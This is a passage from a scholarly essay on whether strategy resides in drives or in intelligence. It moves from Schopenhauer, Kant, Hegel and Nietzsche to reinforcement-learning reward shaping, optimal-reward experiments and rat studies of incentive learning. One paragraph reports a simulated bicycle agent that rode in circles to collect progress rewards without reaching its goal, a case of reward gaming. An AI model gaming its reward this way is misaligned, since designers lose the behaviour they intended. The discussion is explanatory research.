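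Schopenhauer makes one large exception. A few people, whom he calls saints, see so clearly that all willing leads to suffering that their will turns against itself and falls quiet. It is hard to see how the intellect could bring this about if it were only the will's servant. If knowledge can quiet the will even once, the will is not wholly blind to reasons. Schopenhauer needs this exception because his ethics culminates in it.

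In Schopenhauer's account of love, too, a drive does more than push. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, distinguishes two ways in which a creature may act on instinct without reflection. It may be unaware of what it is doing, as Schopenhauer suggests when he compares insects to sleepwalkers. Or it may know what it is doing but not what the action is for. A wolf hunting a moose tracks scents and coordinates with its pack, so it must have some awareness of the hunt. Schopenhauer's lover likewise knows that he is courting someone, and he may think of nothing else. He believes that this particular woman will make him boundlessly happy. According to Schopenhauer, the reproductive drive produces this delusion, and the real purpose is children, which the lover may even dread having. The drive changes how the woman looks to him, and he then uses his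 intelligence to pursue her in the ordinary way.

### Kant and Hegel on giving drives a form

Kant, writing before Schopenhauer, says in a passage Katsafanas quotes that impulses can affect human choice but cannot determine it. *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) adds that an incentive moves a free agent to act only if the agent has taken it up into a maxim, a general rule for the agent's own conduct. The Kant scholar Henry Allison named this the incorporation thesis. Suppose a hungry woman takes a colleague's sandwich from the office fridge. On Kant's view, her hunger led her to take it only because she acted on some rule, such as that being hungry is reason enough to take food that isn't hers, whether or not she put the rule into words.

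Kant argues mainly from responsibility. If hunger moved a thief as wind moves a branch, nobody could blame her for the theft. Philosophers who doubt that people are responsible in this deep sense, as Nietzsche did, will not accept his premise.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a man who claims that he cannot resist his lust when the opportunity arises. Kant asks what he would do if there were a gallows outside the house, ready to hang him immediately afterwards. Presumably he would resist. Hobbes could easily explain this, since the man's last appetite would be his fear of death. Kant then supposes that a ruler threatens the man with the same gallows unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. Kant says the man may not be sure that he would refuse, but will admit that he could. Fear of death could not explain a refusal here, because it would give him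 a motive to lie. Hume might still explain it by a calm passion, such as concern for the victim, and the man's belief that he could refuse is not strong evidence that he could.

Under the incorporation thesis, the woman's hunger contains no more judgement than it did for Hume, but it no longer explains her action by itself, because her rule includes a judgement about when hunger is a good enough reason. Weakness of will is hard to fit into this view, since Leontius would have to adopt a rule in favour of looking at corpses while he cursed himself for looking. Kant recognises a human frailty in which someone adopts a good maxim and fails to live up to it, but then it is unclear which maxim he acted on when he failed. It is also unclear why anyone adopts one maxim rather than another. If the reason is a further maxim, we have to ask why he adopted that one, and Kant concedes that the first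 ground of such choices cannot be explained.

Hegel thought that Kant had kept reason and inclination too far apart. In sections 11 to 21 of the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), he begins with a person who finds in himself many drives, each with many possible objects and ways of being satisfied. Unlike an animal, which has to follow its drives, a person can stand back and pick one. Hegel considers this a poor kind of freedom, though many people think freedom consists in it, because the person did not choose the options. Satisfying one drive also means holding back another, and the decision between them is arbitrary because the drives supply no scale for comparing them.

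People improve on this by aiming at happiness. They then have to compare the drives, along with the means and consequences of satisfying each, and Hegel thinks this comparison already makes the drives somewhat less crude. But happiness still depends on what a particular person happens to enjoy. The last step is to see that the drives have a rational content, which at first lacks a rational form. Hegel thinks they can be arranged in a system, and that the rest of his book describes it. The sexual drive, for instance, takes its place in marriage and family life, and the desire to own things takes its proper form in the law of property.

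Hegel's view is the most thorough alternative to the blind will among these authors, because he holds that the order is already in what the drives aim at. But his best examples, marriage and property law, may have another explanation. These institutions took many generations to develop, and people brought up with them learn to want things in the forms they provide, so the know-how may belong to the institutions. Hegel's rational system of human drives also looks suspiciously like a well-run European state of about 1820.

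### Nietzsche's rival drives

In section 109 of *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche lists six ways of fighting a violent drive. A person can avoid opportunities to satisfy it, so that it withers, or allow it only at fixed times. He can indulge it until it disgusts him, though Nietzsche compares this to a rider who rides his horse to death and breaks his own neck. He can also learn to associate it with a painful thought, use up his energy on other work, or weaken his whole body as ascetics do.

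Nietzsche says that we don't control whether we want to fight a drive, which method we choose, or whether it works, even though his list of methods reads like practical advice for a rational person in control of himself. A drive torments someone only because he has another drive opposed to it, perhaps a love of quiet or a fear of disgrace. That person's intellect is "the blind instrument of another drive" in this struggle. Schopenhauer had called the will blind but thought the intellect could see. For Nietzsche the intellect is blind too, because the person believes he is judging his drive from outside when he is siding with its rival.

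Nietzsche's view explains why reflection can feel impartial to a person who is not being impartial, which Hume's account does not. But it has the same problem as Hobbes's. When someone controls himself, a follower of Nietzsche can name a rival drive, and when someone gives in, the follower can say that the rival was too weak. We can test the claim only if we can identify the rival drive independently of the struggle it is supposed to explain.

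Nietzsche also says that drives interpret, evaluate and adopt perspectives. In section 119 of *Daybreak*, he notes that a sleeper receives much the same stimulation every night, such as church bells and the pressure of the bedclothes, but has very different dreams. He attributes the difference to which drive is active. He thinks the same happens, within narrower limits, when people are awake. If several people are each laughed at as they walk through the market, one hardly notices, another is furious, and a third begins to wonder what laughter is.

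On Katsafanas's reading, a Nietzschean drive is a disposition that gives a person an evaluative orientation. It affects what he notices, how he feels about it and what seems to call for action. A habitually aggressive man, for example, takes a distracted cashier's inattention as a snub. Rudeness already seems justified by the time he thinks about what to do, so he is not inventing an excuse for a blind urge. Katsafanas takes from Freud the distinction between a drive's aim and its object. The aim of this man's drive, aggressive activity, stays the same for life. The object is whoever is available, so if the cashier is charming he may shout at another driver on the way home.

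Katsafanas uses this account to argue against a view of deliberation that he finds in both Locke and Kant, on which a person who reflects on a desire can step back from it and ask whether it is a good reason to act. He adapts an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A mother dislikes her daughter-in-law and asks herself whether the dislike is fair. She recalls how vulgar and brusque the young woman is, and concludes that it is. But she sees the young woman as vulgar partly because she herself is jealous. Since her jealousy affects the evidence she reasons from, careful reasoning from that evidence will not reveal it.

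In Murdoch's original story, however, the mother corrects herself. She admits that she may be snobbish and jealous, looks again, and comes to find the same behaviour fresh and spontaneous. Even if some other drive made her look again, as a disciple of Nietzsche would say, reflection changed what she saw, so her first attitude was not permanently blind to reasons. Katsafanas himself rejects the view, which he attributes to Brian Leiter, that conscious choices have no effect on what people do. He thinks choices cause actions, but drives often guide the choices. He also notes that Nietzsche praises strong individuals who can resist a stimulus and suspend a decision.

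A drive of this kind pushes a person to act and supplies a judgement about what matters, but it does not plan. It makes the cashier look rude, and the man then uses his general knowledge of words and people to come up with the insult. His other abilities are working with a view of the situation that the drive has already altered. If Katsafanas is right, the picture of a separate, neutral intelligence is therefore wrong about neutrality, even where a drive contains no strategy.

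### Are drives small agents?

Nietzsche often uses stronger language. He writes that every drive wants to be master and tries to philosophise in that spirit, which suggests a crowd of little people inside each person. Some scholars take this more or less literally. Katsafanas (2013), reviewing Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick's book on *Beyond Good and Evil*, reports that in their account, drives issue commands, recognise one another's authority, and develop and defend their own accounts of reality. On this reading, a drive outranks others because they accept its right to rule, not merely because it is stronger.

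Philosophers call such inner agents homunculi, Latin for "little men", and the usual objection is that they explain a mind with smaller minds. Saying that a person deliberates and gives orders because their drives do explains little, since we would then have to explain how the drives do it.

Clark and Dudrick reply, as Julia Annas did on Plato's behalf, that the parts are simpler than the whole. This would be a good answer if these parts were simpler, because an explanation can break a complicated ability into simpler ones until nothing mysterious remains. But Katsafanas doubts that giving and obeying commands is simpler than the rest of human agency. To obey a command, one has to notice it, understand it, and be moved by it to act.

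Clark and Dudrick point out that chimpanzees and wolves have ranks without thinking of themselves as members of a political order, and suggest that drives might have ranks without being conscious of anything. Katsafanas answers that a chimpanzee that gives way to a superior need not have the concept of rank, but is certainly aware of the menacing animal in front of it. Chimpanzees are also among the cleverest animals, so the comparison makes the problem worse if the theory needs parts of the mind to be as clever as they are. Ants have ordered societies without recognising authority, so they are not an example of the authority that Clark and Dudrick want.

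He also draws an objection from Nietzsche's own writings, in which Nietzsche mocks the idea of a unified self and calls the ego a fable. If drives were selves, Nietzsche would only have discovered that each person contains more selves than anyone thought, and the idea of a unified self would survive.

Katsafanas avoids treating drives as little people inside us by denying that a drive can evaluate anything on its own. The whole person evaluates under the drive's influence, much as a person, not a mood, finds the weather depressing. But if drives are merely dispositions, Nietzsche's language no longer fits them. Nobody would call a disposition to forget one's keys every morning a perspective on the world. John Richardson proposes that a drive's values are just the goals that selection has directed it towards. Katsafanas replies that natural selection has strongly disposed an ascetic towards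 sex, yet the ascetic does not value it. In *Value, affect, drive* he argues that a person values something only if a drive gives them a feeling for it and they do not disapprove of that feeling. The ascetic fails the second condition. But that condition gives the reflecting self back some of the role that Nietzsche wanted to take from it.

Katsafanas has the better theory of the mind, because it explains how drives can affect judgement without giving each drive a judgement of its own. But as a reading of Nietzsche, it requires taking less literally several passages where he describes drives as rulers and philosophers. Tom Stern (2015), in *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives*, argues against the assumption behind the dispute, that Nietzsche had a theory of drives.

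## Does training put strategy into the goal or into the planner?

It is hard to find out how much of what people do about hunger comes from the hunger itself, because nobody can put one person's hunger into another person with a worse memory. This kind of experiment is easy with a reinforcement learning agent, because engineers can write the reward and the planner as separate pieces of code, move know-how from one to the other, and watch what the agent does. Researchers have done this since the 1990s, mostly to make agents learn faster. They found that the same know-how can often go in either place, and that the choice matters mainly when the agent has little foresight, time or memory.

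### Hints that leave the goal alone

An agent that is rewarded only at the end of a long task may wander for a very long time before it finds anything to learn from. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping, but these can teach the agent badly wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, because it earned a reward on one side of each circle and lost nothing on the other. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

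Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number (usually just below 1) by which a reward shrinks for each step the agent has to wait for it. The theorem is that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potentials are and wherever the agent's actions lead. The reason is that the extra rewards along any route cancel:

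$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The terms for all the states in the middle cancel. The term for the final state also disappears, either because the run ends in a state with zero potential or because discounting shrinks it towards zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started and so cannot favour one policy over another. Without discounting, a bicycle that returns to its starting point gains no net reward from the hints. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy look best unless the engineer knows something more about the environment.

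The potentials can contain a lot of knowledge. Klassen points out that if Φ is the optimal value function, which gives the total reward the best policy would earn from each state, every state in the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero. The hints then contain the whole solution, but the best policy is the same as under the original reward.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for some agents there is no clear answer to whether these hints are part of what the agent wants or part of what it expects. His proof concerns Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of the total future reward that each action in each state will bring. One learner receives the extra rewards. The other does not, but its starting estimates for the actions in each state s are higher by Φ(s). If the two have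 the same experiences, their estimates change by exactly the same amounts. They also choose each action with the same probability, provided that they choose by comparing the estimates within a state, as almost all such learners do. The same behavior can therefore come from a reward for making progress or from optimistic starting estimates alone.

The result extends to several related methods. For agents that adjust their policies directly instead of keeping a table, *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that shaping of this kind has no effect on the average adjustment. The shaping can, however, make individual adjustments noisier.

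Planners allow the same exchange. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it looks some moves ahead and roughly scores the positions it reaches. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) proved that every such scoring rule has an equivalent set of potential-based rewards, and vice versa. The two totals for any line of play differ only by an amount that depends on the starting position. An engineer who wants the program to favour control of the centre can therefore write that preference into either the scoring rule or the reward, and with the paper's planning methods the program will play the same moves.

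### A corridor with a blocked door

A small example shows where the two arrangements differ. Four states, numbered 0 to 3, lie in a row, and an agent can step left or right. Entering state 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 1 in state 2, 0.9 in state 1 and 0.81 in state 0, because each extra step delays the reward. State 3 has value 0 because no reward follows it. Using these values as the potentials gives the following rewards.

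| Move | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead and takes the move with the higher reward walks straight from state 1 to the goal in two steps, because only steps to the left are penalized. This agent has almost no planner, and its reward contains the entire route. With the original reward, both moves from state 1 give 0, so a one-step agent has no basis for choosing between them. If it breaks ties at random, it needs five steps on average to reach the goal.

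Suppose the door between 2 and 3 is now blocked, a new passage leads from 0 directly to 3, and the agent can still correctly predict the result of its next step. From state 1 it walks to state 2, as before. Pushing at the blocked door leaves it in state 2 and scores 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, while turning back scores −0.19, so it pushes at the door forever. If it had started in state 0, it would have taken the new passage at once, because that move scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

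Give exactly the same reward to a planner that looks far ahead, and it turns round. Pushing for ever adds up to −1, since each −0.1 is worth nine-tenths of the one before. The way round costs 0.19 and then 0.171 and ends with a gain of 0.19, which comes to −0.19 after discounting. (Looking three steps ahead is already enough.)

This reward contains the whole route to the old door, so it is not blind to means. But the far-sighted planner doesn't need that information, because the theorem guarantees that it would have chosen the same route with the bare reward of 1. The strategy in the reward determines what the agent does only when the agent is short-sighted. So we need to know about both the goal and the planner to tell whether a goal will steer an agent down a particular path.

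An out-of-date strategy can also be worse than none. After the door closes, the better-informed agent never gets out, while the ignorant one-step agent, which has the original reward and breaks ties at random, gets out from state 2 in seven steps on average. It moves at random until it reaches state 0, where the passage gives a reward of 1.

The one-step agent would eventually leave the door if it could learn. A Q-learner trained in the old corridor, without shaping, begins with an estimate of 1 for going right from state 2 and 0.81 for going back. With a learning rate of one half, each failed push lowers the first estimate by five per cent, so the Q-learner turns back after the fifth push. It then walks up and down for a while, but as its estimates fall it eventually tries the other end. By Wiewiora's result, a Q-learner with the shaped reward would behave the same way. The one-step agent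 stays at the door because it keeps no estimates that experience could correct, and its reward for walking right never changes.

### The best reward for a limited agent

Potential-based shaping leaves the designer's goal in place, but a designer might do better to give the agent a different goal. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had argued that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because calculation takes time. They proposed looking instead for the program that does best on a given machine. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, applied much the same idea to rewards. They separate the reward the agent learns from and the fitness by which somebody else, such as a designer or natural selection, judges its life. The best reward is then

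$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{Fitness}(h)\,\big]$$

where h is the whole history of an agent that learns from the reward r, and the average is over the environments in which it might find itself. This optimal reward problem has the same nested form as the formula from Hubinger and colleagues for learned optimisers.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps in which it was not hungry, and each meal kept hunger away for one step. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, but only −0.01 when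 it was hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and 0.04 worked best. Agents with certain other reward functions spent far more time free of thirst but did not eat often enough.

The winning reward therefore contains some strategy, since thirst matters only because it prevents eating. Lorenz's view of Plato, that appetite can love money without knowing what money is for, would fit this reward rather well. The reward makes thirst bad in itself and includes nothing about why. It also includes nothing about where the water is. Food and water moved to different corners from one lifetime to another, so each agent had to learn the way for itself. Singh and colleagues expected this division. The reward stores what is true in all the environments, and the agent's learned estimates store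 what is true in its own. (Shard theory, a more recent account of what trained agents want, gives a larger role to attachments that an agent learns during its own life.)

In another experiment, the agent had to open a box and eat the food inside on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent slightly more reward when a box was half open. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which did nothing for its fitness, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. An observer who watched only those early steps might call this play.

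*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) directly varied how far ahead an agent could look. The agent, a simulated bird, looked for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. The designer cared only about worms eaten, but the bird could also receive a reward for doing something it had not done recently in the same place. A bird that could not look ahead acted at random, so no reward helped it. With eight steps of foresight, the bird could always find a path to a worm and did best when rewarded for worms alone. At depths in between, the novelty reward helped greatly, in some cases as much as looking two steps further ahead.

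Poor information had an even larger effect. In the next experiment the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. When rewarded only for worms, it ate about one worm in every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one in every 167. The best mixture of rewards weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and with it the bird ate one worm in about 13 steps. A bird that could keep track of where it had already looked ate one in about nine steps. The bird rewarded only for worms had the designer's exact goal and no limit on its planning, yet it did far worse than chance, apparently because it was planning with a badly mistaken model of its world.

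The strategy in a reward can remain useful when the obstacle changes, although in the corridor it was tied to one map. Another world had a dark room in which the bird could not tell two squares apart. With a reward for worms alone, the bird kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised the bird for being in places where its predictions had been poor, and it learned to walk round the room. This raised its catch from 0.0138 worms a step to 0.0895. Sorg and colleagues then tested the same reward in a world with no dark room but with a large fan that blew the bird away from its food. There it caught 0.0782 worms a step, compared with 0.0335 with a reward for worms alone and 0.0806 with the best reward for that world.

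Unlike potential-based hints, an unrestricted reward can favour one of two equally long routes between the same two places. The hints cancel along the way, so both routes earn the same total from them. Sorg and colleagues argue in their 2011 paper that this difference matters for planners that sample only some of the possible futures, because such planners make errors all along a route as well as at the point where they stop looking. A planner that considers every future up to its limit gains nothing from the extra freedom.

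These experiments used tiny worlds, and the researchers built the rewards from ingredients they expected to help. The results show that a process that selects rewards by results can favour rewards with strategy in them, but not that training a large neural network will do the same, since training can also improve the network's planning or its knowledge of the world. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would do just as well with the designer's own goal as with a separate inner reward. If so, strategy in the goal makes up for weaknesses elsewhere in the agent.

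### Rewards that a program learns

Trying thousands of rewards one after another is slow, so later researchers let a program find them. Gupta and colleagues nest two levels of training. The inner level trains a policy on a blend of the designer's real goal and hints, and the outer level adjusts the blend until the policy does well on the real goal. If a hint is harmful, the outer level can reduce its weight to zero.

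Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) went further in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* and had a neural network produce the reward from the agent's whole history. The network served many agents in turn, each starting with no knowledge, and was trained so that those agents would earn more of the real reward over their lifetimes. In one task, the agents could collect three kinds of object whose values changed between lifetimes. The first kind could be very good or very bad, the second was never good, and the third was never bad. The learned reward led new agents to try the first and third kinds, avoid the second, and then keep collecting whichever had turned out better. This sensible exploration strategy was stored entirely in the reward.

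The researchers then switched the effects of the agents' movement commands. A policy carried over from earlier lifetimes failed because its commands now did different things. The learned reward still worked, since it encouraged agents to get certain objects and each new agent learned for itself how to move. Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between storing what to do and storing how to do it. But "what to do" here includes a good deal of strategy, such as which objects are worth testing and when to stop testing them. A goal can evidently contain a lot of one kind of strategy and none of another. Aristotle's doctor would be in a similar position if she had worked out which drug to give but did not yet know how to use a syringe.

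### Computing an answer or reusing one

In the corridor, the far-sighted agent works out its route each time, while the one-step agent relies on potentials that somebody worked out beforehand. Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, drew this contrast in general terms in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). Direct optimisation searches for a good answer to the present problem. Amortised optimisation learns from many past problems a function that maps a problem straight to an answer. Of the two noughts-and-crosses programs described earlier, the one that calculates its moves is a direct optimiser, while the other looks up answers that somebody else has already found.

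Direct optimisation takes a lot of computation every time. The worm-hunting bird has five possible actions at each step, so there are 390,625 possible eight-step plans, and each further step multiplies the number by five. Russell and Subramanian mention a kind of chess program that would always find the right move in the end but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A direct optimiser also needs a model of what its actions will lead to, and the bird that planned with a bad model starved. But a direct optimiser can take on a new goal at once. If the designer of the corridor wants the agent to go to state 0 instead of state 3, the designer only has to give a planner the new goal.

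An amortised system does most of its computation during training, so afterwards it can produce an answer in a single pass through the network. It can exploit recurring patterns, and it needs to learn only what is relevant to its reward about its environment. Millidge argues that these advantages explain why machine learning so often relies on such systems. But a policy that is excellent for one reward may be very poor for another, and the system may have nothing from which to work out a better one. The potentials for the old corridor specify perfectly how to reach state 3 through the door on the right, but they are no use for reaching state 0, and the agent that relied on them kept pushing when the door closed.

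Amortised know-how is therefore more likely to be tied to a particular goal, while a direct optimiser is closer to Carlsmith's picture of a goal slot with an engine beside it. Few capable systems are purely one or the other. AlphaGo searched through possible lines of play, but used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge the positions it reached. Sorg and colleagues proved an equivalence that would, in principle, allow those judgements of positions to be put into the reward instead. Even a program that plans may thus depend on stored strategy, and an engineer's choice to count that strategy as part of the planner can be partly a matter of convention.

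If all strategy were put into the goal, the agent would need no intelligence. An engineer could write a reward function that rewards exactly the right action in every state, and even the simplest agent would then behave perfectly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) raises a related worry about defining goals in terms of behaviour. An agent would only have to carry out the policy that defines its goal, and surely intelligence involves more than that. The paper instead defines a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, without reference to the agent's environment. The agent then has to find out which histories are possible and how to bring about a good one. This definition is useful, but it does not keep strategy out of goals, because someone who knew the layout of the old corridor could still write down a preference for histories with more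 steps to the right.

### What an agent needs for many goals

Stored strategy works well for an agent with one goal in one kind of environment, but an agent with many different goals would soon need a very large set of instructions if it stored separate ones for each goal. In *General Agents Need World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that receive goals as instructions, including goals with many steps, such as reaching one state and then another. They prove that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of these goals, its policy contains an approximate model of its environment, meaning the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

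The proof extracts the model by asking the agent to make choices. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often pulling a lever turns on a light. She tells the agent to pull the lever a hundred times and gives it a choice of two goals: see the light at most 20 times, or see it more than 20 times. She sets up the task so that the agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. She then repeats the choice with a threshold of 21, then 22, and so on. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first at about 30, the light must come on about 30 per cent of the time. Longer goals give a more precise estimate, and an agent that fails more often gives a worse one. Single-step goals don't reveal the probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is more likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

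The theorem explains why broad competence cannot consist of a collection of blind pushes. An agent with good answers to so many questions about the lever must have information about it that doesn't belong to any one goal. But the proof requires that the environment have a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them completely and get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. Real environments rarely meet all these conditions. The agent must also perform well on odd goals, such as seeing a light at most 29 times in a hundred, and an agent that is good at ordinary tasks might not be good at these.

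Even where these conditions hold, the theorem concerns what an investigator could work out from the agent's choices. It doesn't establish that the agent contains a separate model or plans by consulting one. An enormous table listing the right action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem, and an investigator could extract the same probabilities from it. Experiments are needed to determine whether researchers can find a separate goal or planner inside a real network. And because the theorem's agents get their goals as instructions, we can conclude little from the theorem about an agent that pursues only one goal. A bird that wants only worms, for example, doesn't need most of the knowledge those agents would need.

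## How does a crude drive come to steer intelligent behaviour?

Engineers can read a simulated bird's reward from its code. Psychologists can't do this with a rat, but they can change how much it values a food and watch which of its actions change. They have found that a change in hunger or thirst often doesn't affect a learned action until the rat has tasted the food in that new state. An appetite for salt, however, can make a rat immediately approach something it has always avoided. A theory of how simple signals produce sophisticated wants should explain both results.

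### What is the rat working for?

A rat that presses a lever for sugar may do so because it expects sugar and wants it, or out of habit, because pressing has produced sugar so often that the sight of the lever is enough to make it press. Like the two noughts-and-crosses programs, the two kinds of rat behave alike until something changes.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson that tested whether rats press a lever out of habit or to get what it delivers. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they gave the rats pellets together with an injection that made them ill, and repeated this until the rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats had the pellets and injections at separate times. When the rats went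 back to the lever, it no longer delivered pellets, so they could not have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets still pressed less than the others. If they had been pressing out of habit, this dislike would have made no difference. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation, and they call an action that passes it goal-directed.

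The same action can pass the devaluation test at one stage of training and fail it at another. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of ten or eleven rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, then devalued the food by letting them eat it for an hour before the test. Only the rats trained for eight days pressed less. The failure after 16 days fits the usual idea that long practice turns an action into a habit. The failure after two days is more surprising because it suggests that the rats were not yet pressing for that particular food.

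### Thirst and the first taste

If a rat presses a lever because it values the food, it should press more when it is hungrier. Balleine tested this in 1992, in a study that Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) summarise in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*. He trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a new food, then made them hungry and tested them without delivering any food. Hunger had no detectable effect on how fast they pressed unless they had eaten the new food while hungry before the test, in which case they pressed significantly more. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while hungry slowed down when full only if they had already eaten the food when full.

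Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same with thirst. Their rats had free access to water on some days and went 22.5 hours without it on others. Half tasted a flavoured solution only on thirsty days, and the other half only on days with water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while they were not thirsty. In the final test, when the lever again delivered nothing, the seven rats that were thirsty and had tasted the solution while thirsty pressed more than the other three groups of seven. Rats that were just as thirsty but had never tasted the solution in that state pressed no more than rats that were not thirsty. When the lever began to deliver the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed much faster than the rest.

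These results count against the idea of a drive as an engine. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all of an animal's needs feed a single general drive. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) gives his formula: the strength of a response equals the strength of the habit multiplied by the drive. If Hull were right, both thirsty groups should have pressed more from the start. General excitement can't explain the result either. In another experiment by Lopez and Paredes-Olay, each rat learned to press one lever for sucrose and another for maltodextrin, a carbohydrate, but had tasted only one of the two while thirsty. When the rat was thirsty again, it favoured the lever for the one it had tasted while thirsty.

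What the rats had to do first is called incentive learning, a theory from Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*. A rat learns how good a drink is from its own reaction when it drinks. Thirst changes that reaction, but the rat chooses its actions using a record of earlier reactions, which changes only when it drinks again. Schopenhauer's man similarly discovered from his own delight how much he had wanted his plan to succeed.

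Young rats may have to learn to look for food when they are hungry, as well as how to get it. Burton and Balleine cite a study in which rat pups deprived of food did not look for any unless they had eaten while hungry before. The same was true of water.

However, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats would give up an action after a single bout of illness, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues think this depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar water in one session. Half of the rats received the injection immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, which was too late to put them off sugar water. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but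 the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats that tasted sugar water again after the illness cut back on the first action as well.

### The salt lever

The salt experiment tested reactions to a signal rather than actions that earn something. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted twelve rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. When one lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. Pressing the levers made no difference. After at least fifty pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

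The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a salt shortage, which none of them had ever experienced. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt. The first time they saw it, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. They didn't taste the salty water again until later that day, and this time they mostly showed signs of liking it. Five days later, when their salt levels had returned to normal, they again found the lever partly repulsive. Twelve rats is a small group, but nearly all of them behaved this way. Learning in the new state cannot explain their reaction to the lever's first appearance.

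In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue that the rats must have remembered that the lever meant a salty taste. A running score of how bad the lever had been, like an entry in a Q-learner's table, would have stayed negative. Recalling how they had felt about strong salt before would not have helped either, because every memory of it was unpleasant. The rats needed some way to work out a new value from the expected taste and the present state of their bodies.

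Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from earlier work, which in simplified form is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here r is the value the rat has learned for the lever, κ represents the state of its body and brain, and the last term is the discounted value of whatever comes later. If the rat is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learned value doesn't change. Suppose the learned value is −2 and nothing comes later. If the shortage raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the lever's value becomes about +1. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why it affected only the salt lever. To explain that, κ has to apply specifically to signs of salt, and the rat has to have learned that this lever signals salt.

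Salt appetite evidently comes with built-in information that a salty taste is good when the body is short of salt, but with none about levers. It may also be a special case, since *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* notes that no other food is known to switch between punishment and reward in this way. But Burton and Balleine report the same general division for other needs: reactions to a signal can shift directly with the state of the body, whereas a goal-directed action usually doesn't change until the animal has tasted the food or drink in that state.

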